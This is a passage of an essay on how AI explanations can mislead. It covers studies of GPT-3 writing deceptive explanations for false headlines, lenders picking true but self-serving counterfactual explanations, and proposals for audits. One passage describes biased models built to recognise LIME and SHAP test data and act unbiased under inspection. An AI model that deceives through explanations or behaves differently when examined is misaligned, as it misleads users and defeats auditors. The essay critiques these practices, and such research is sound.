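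A wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also reduced belief in true headlines more than wrong verdicts alone did.

Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more convincing. Honest explanations often confirm what readers already believe, which leaves less room for their ratings to change.

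Deceptive explanations of false headlines were less effective when the reason didn't support the conclusion. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives an example. To support a false headline that Planned Parenthood, an American abortion provider, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", GPT-3 wrote that the organization was launching a bus tour, which would not make the headline true. But people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

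The earlier version also contains a mistake that shows how easily a plausible reason can get past careful readers. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and labels as honest an explanation that the box has matte black paint. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange, as the supposedly deceptive explanation says. (This was a trivia question, and the 2025 results cover only headlines.)

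GPT-3 is an old model, and the researchers selected its best explanations. The experiment is therefore evidence of what a deployer who wanted to deceive people could achieve, not of how often language models mislead people in ordinary use.

### A true explanation that sells something

A lender can steer an applicant without saying anything false. Suppose the bank's formula also adds two points for customers who hold its premium account, which costs 15 euros a month, and two points for those who pay their bills by direct debit, which is free. The applicant does neither and scores 3. Either change would bring her to 5, the score she needs. The bank writes, "With a premium account, you would have been approved." She opens one and pays 180 euros a year, although switching to direct debit would have qualified her for free.

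Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, show how much choice a lender can have in how it explains a refusal. They ran ten programs that generate counterfactual explanations on the same refused credit applicant, and nine found an explanation. The explanations varied widely. One program suggested having a bank account, while another suggested having other investments. Some programs also involve chance, so a company can rerun them until it gets an answer it likes. It could also discriminate by suggesting easy changes to the customers it wants and impossible ones to everyone else.

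A lender could also use an explanation to mislead an applicant about the price of a loan. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the lender could tell her how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate without mentioning what would get her a lower one. She might conclude that no cheaper loan was available.

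Advertising could add another motive. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) simulated a lender that sold advertising space beside its explanations. By favouring explanations that attracted expensive advertisements, the lender raised its advertising revenue by 110%, from about 6 cents per application to about 12.5 cents. This gain was small even though the simulation assumed that some features were worth ten times as much to advertisers as others. A bank has a much stronger motive to sell its own account for 180 euros a year.

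The bank's message about the premium account is manipulative on most theories of manipulation, though for different reasons. If manipulation is hidden influence, the message qualifies because the applicant can't see that the bank had another answer and chose this one for profit. In Noggle's view, it is manipulative if the bank wants her to conclude that the premium account is her best option, because that conclusion is false even though the message is true. In Klenk's view, it is enough that the bank chose the message without caring whether it gave her a good reason to open the account.

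The idea that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason is harder to apply here, since she reasons well from a true statement. Sunstein's wider version probably covers the case, because she can't reflect on an option nobody has mentioned.

The answer would be different if the formula gave no points for direct debits. The premium account might then be her easiest way to qualify, and telling her about it would help her even though the bank profits. A regulator therefore needs to know what else the bank could have said in order to judge the message.

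### When nobody means to mislead

Ehsan and Riedl use the term "explainability pitfalls" for harm that explanations cause without anyone intending it. Their example is a study in which people watched videos of three robots collecting food supplies. The robots behaved identically but gave different explanations. One displayed only its numerical estimates of how good each possible move was, without labels. Nobody told participants what the numbers meant, and the numbers did not show why one move was better than another.

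The numbers increased trust, which the researchers had not expected. People with a background in AI associated mathematics with logical thinking and rated this robot as more intelligent, even though they found it the hardest to understand. Many thought they would be able to use the numbers later. People without that background saw the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

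This would not count as manipulation on accounts that require an intention. But if a company learned that meaningless numbers made customers trust its product and kept the numbers for that reason, it would be manipulating people, even though the design began as an honest mistake. A company that saw the evidence and ignored it would at least be reckless, which is enough for manipulation on Marcia Baron's account if the company also aims to influence its customers.

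### Standards instead of silence

The experiments support auditing explanations rather than abolishing them, much as governments respond to misleading company accounts by requiring audits. In the headline study, about 70% of the increase in belief in false headlines came from the wrong verdict alone, so removing the explanations would have left most of the harm. In the bail study, the explanation that mentioned race and gender kept trust down to 10%, almost as low as the model's actual rules did.

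Giving people more information is not enough, though. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which uses selected data to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide. In the bar exam study, the people who received the most information trusted the model more than those who received the least, because the added information left out the two facts that mattered.

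Faithfulness checks would catch some abuses, such as falsely blaming the applicant's income. Measuring fidelity would not be enough, because an explanation can match nearly all of a model's outputs and still hide the model's use of race. An auditor would have to rerun the model on realistic applications with only race changed. Goethals and colleagues cite 2020 work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built biased models that looked harmless when examined with LIME and SHAP. Those methods test a model on altered data that may not resemble any real applicant, so a model can be built to recognize such data and produce unbiased outputs on it. Even a perfect faithfulness check would not flag the bank's message about its premium account, because the message is true.

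Because explanations are selective, there should be limits on who chooses them. Goethals and colleagues want governments to consult the people affected, agree on which explanation method companies should use in each situation, and require independent audits. Until then, they would require companies to disclose their method and its settings. Disclosure would make it harder for companies to switch methods quietly, but few applicants could work out what another method would have shown them.

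Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. A bank with such a duty could not hide a free option to sell an expensive one. To enforce the duty, a court would need a record of the explanations the bank had considered and rejected.

Applicants could also explore the model themselves. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students question the biased bail model from different angles, only one trusted it. Six people are far too few to settle the matter, but the result is encouraging. However, people who can ask enough questions may be able to reconstruct the model, so companies that fear copying or cheating will resist. An outside body that chose explanations for applicants would have to ask about their private lives to know which changes each person could manage.

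Developers also need a better test of explanations than whether people like them. In the bar exam study, people given the most information averaged 34.2 on a scale of satisfaction with the explanation, compared with 26.4 in the other groups, but they were more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. A better test is to plant errors or biases in a system, then count how many people notice them and how often people reject correct outputs. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that poor explanations can cause misplaced distrust as well as misplaced trust.

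Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts test a system's predictions against real outcomes than rely on explanations. Such a test could have shown that the bar exam model was less accurate than predicting that everyone would pass. But the woman whom the bank refused would not learn from it how to get her next application approved.

For people in her position, the most useful test of an explanation is what they do after reading it and what that costs them. Barocas and colleagues call for this kind of research, and the bank's records would make it easy. If most applicants who received the message bought a premium account and hardly any set up a direct debit, a regulator could see the harm without proving what the bank intended.
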